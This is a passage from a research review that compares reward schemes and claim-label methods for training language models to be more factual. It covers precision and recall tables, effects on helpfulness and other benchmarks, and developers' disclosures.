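| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.4% / 63.2% | 54.4% / 73.5% | 54.6% / 74.8% | 65.3% / 69.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% / 67.7% | 63.0% / 80.6% | 62.6% / 81.0% | 70.4% / 79.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.1% / 75.0% | 55.5% / 73.4% | 54.9% / 73.2% | 64.1% / 68.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.2% / 79.4% | 60.3% / 78.0% | 62.7% / 76.2% | 70.8% / 73.1% |
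| Qwen3 14B | 62.7% / 79.9% | 64.9% / 81.1% | 63.8% / 80.7% | 72.5% / 78.8% |

Neither reward raised average precision by more than 2.5 points on any model. The average $F_1$ score of Llama 3.1 8B rose by more than 6 points, almost entirely because recall improved. On the especially hard Factory questions, the VeriScore reward lowered the Llama model's precision from 58.9% to 50.1%, whereas Chen, Kulikov and colleagues report a rise from 22.2% to 54.8%.

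The rewards probably did not cause the rise in recall. The binary reward gives no credit for extra claims, so it should not make answers more detailed, yet recall on both Llama models rose as much with it as with the VeriScore reward. On the Qwen3 models, recall changed little with either reward. The Llama models could not originally reason at length before answering, so the researchers first trained them to do so. If the "before" scores come from models without that training, the training could explain the difference between the Llama and Qwen3 results.

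Qwen3 8B has been trained with the same kind of VeriScore reward in two papers, with very different results on biographies. Its precision rose from 23.8% to 48.3% when Chen, Asai and colleagues trained it, but fell from 30.7% to 29.7% in *Only Say What You Know*. Competitors may tune baselines badly, but that alone doesn't explain the difference, because Chen, Asai and colleagues were also promoting a rival reward. Both rewards failed in the later paper, so the cause is more likely something its two runs shared, such as the training questions or the number of steps, than a defect in either reward, though nobody has isolated it.

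The rival method also learns from claim labels, so the paper is weaker evidence against the labels than against the two rewards. VeriScore checks the claims in each step of the model's reasoning, and a program marks the step "reliable" if enough of them are supported (a threshold of 40% to 50% worked best). GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer so that it is based only on reliable steps. In a check of 1,000 rewritten answers, precision had risen from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of them added nothing to what was in the original reasoning and answer. The model then learns to mark its own steps and base its answer on the reliable ones, through ordinary supervised training on about 5,000 questions.

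This raised precision by 7.5 to 10.6 points, but it somewhat lowered recall on the Qwen3 models and cut the length of their answers by more than half. As usual, the evidence is weakened because VeriScore both supplied the labels and graded the results, and because the method's inventors reported the gain. Still, the result is consistent with Liu and Wang's experiments, in which teaching a model to judge its own claims and then leaving out the doubtful ones also helped more than the reward did.

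### Helpfulness, style and other subjects

Lin and colleagues' original results for FLAME suggested that factuality training needn't make a chatbot less helpful. But the rebuilt version of FLAME had a win rate of only 37.7% against a model with ordinary preference training, or 38.6% after correcting for length.

More than half of the 12-point shortfall from 50% may have arisen before preference training. Against the same opponent, the model fine-tuned on human answers won 26.1% of comparisons, and the one fine-tuned partly on the pre-trained model's own answers won 19.3%. The rebuilt fine-tuning data also lacked some examples from the original recipe that teach the model to rate answers. Amatya and colleagues had to replace the unreleased judges with their own and use a newer version of GPT-4 as the rater, so they don't claim to know what caused the loss. Lin and colleagues observed that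 FLAME's models tend to give less detail about unfamiliar subjects, and a rater that favours detail would penalise that.

Harm to other skills seems confined to open-ended conversation. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B on ten general benchmarks.

| Test | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 54.7% | 42.2% | 53.9% |
| Arena-Hard (difficult requests) | 18.7% | 14.9% | 17.9% |
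| IFEval (exact instructions) | 87.2% | 88.7% | 85.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.8% | 92.2% | 93.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 83.5% | 83.4% | 86.1% |
| Average of all ten | 61.6% | 59.6% | 62.2% |

Mathematics and programming scores hardly changed, probably because the training questions contained little of either. The good result for the binary reward is partly due to selection, because the researchers stopped training once any of these benchmarks had dropped by more than 10%. The VeriScore run's AlpacaEval score had fallen by 23%, so either the stopping rule didn't apply to that run or the drop happened between two checks.

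There is little evidence on style. Chen, Asai and colleagues print one pair of answers in which the model trained on the VeriScore reward writes in generalities and the other model gives specific guidance. They chose the example and were arguing for the second model, but the example is consistent with the falling AlpacaEval score.

Training on long answers with the binary reward also taught the model to abstain on short questions. On GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, the share of wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3%. The published figures imply that correct answers also fell, from about 49% to 44%. That tradeoff might suit a medical service but not a student revising for an exam.

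Training on other subjects can also affect factuality. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues compared two models trained to reason at length with similar models that lacked this training. DeepSeek-R1's factual precision was 10 points lower than DeepSeek-V3's, and QwQ-32B's was 13 points lower than Qwen 2.5 32B's. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code lowered precision, though they didn't test this. A developer who adds factuality training early and reasoning training later should therefore measure precision again at the end.

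### What developers have disclosed

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, who work mostly at Meta, have released their training code and data. They describe a research model and make no claims about Meta's products. Baichuan disclosed more in its 2026 report on the medical model M3, where it describes a reward that includes a penalty for false claims.

OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 also describes a judge that looks for false claims, but presents it as a way to measure how often a finished model is wrong. Publishing such error rates is not evidence that a company trains on the judge's labels.
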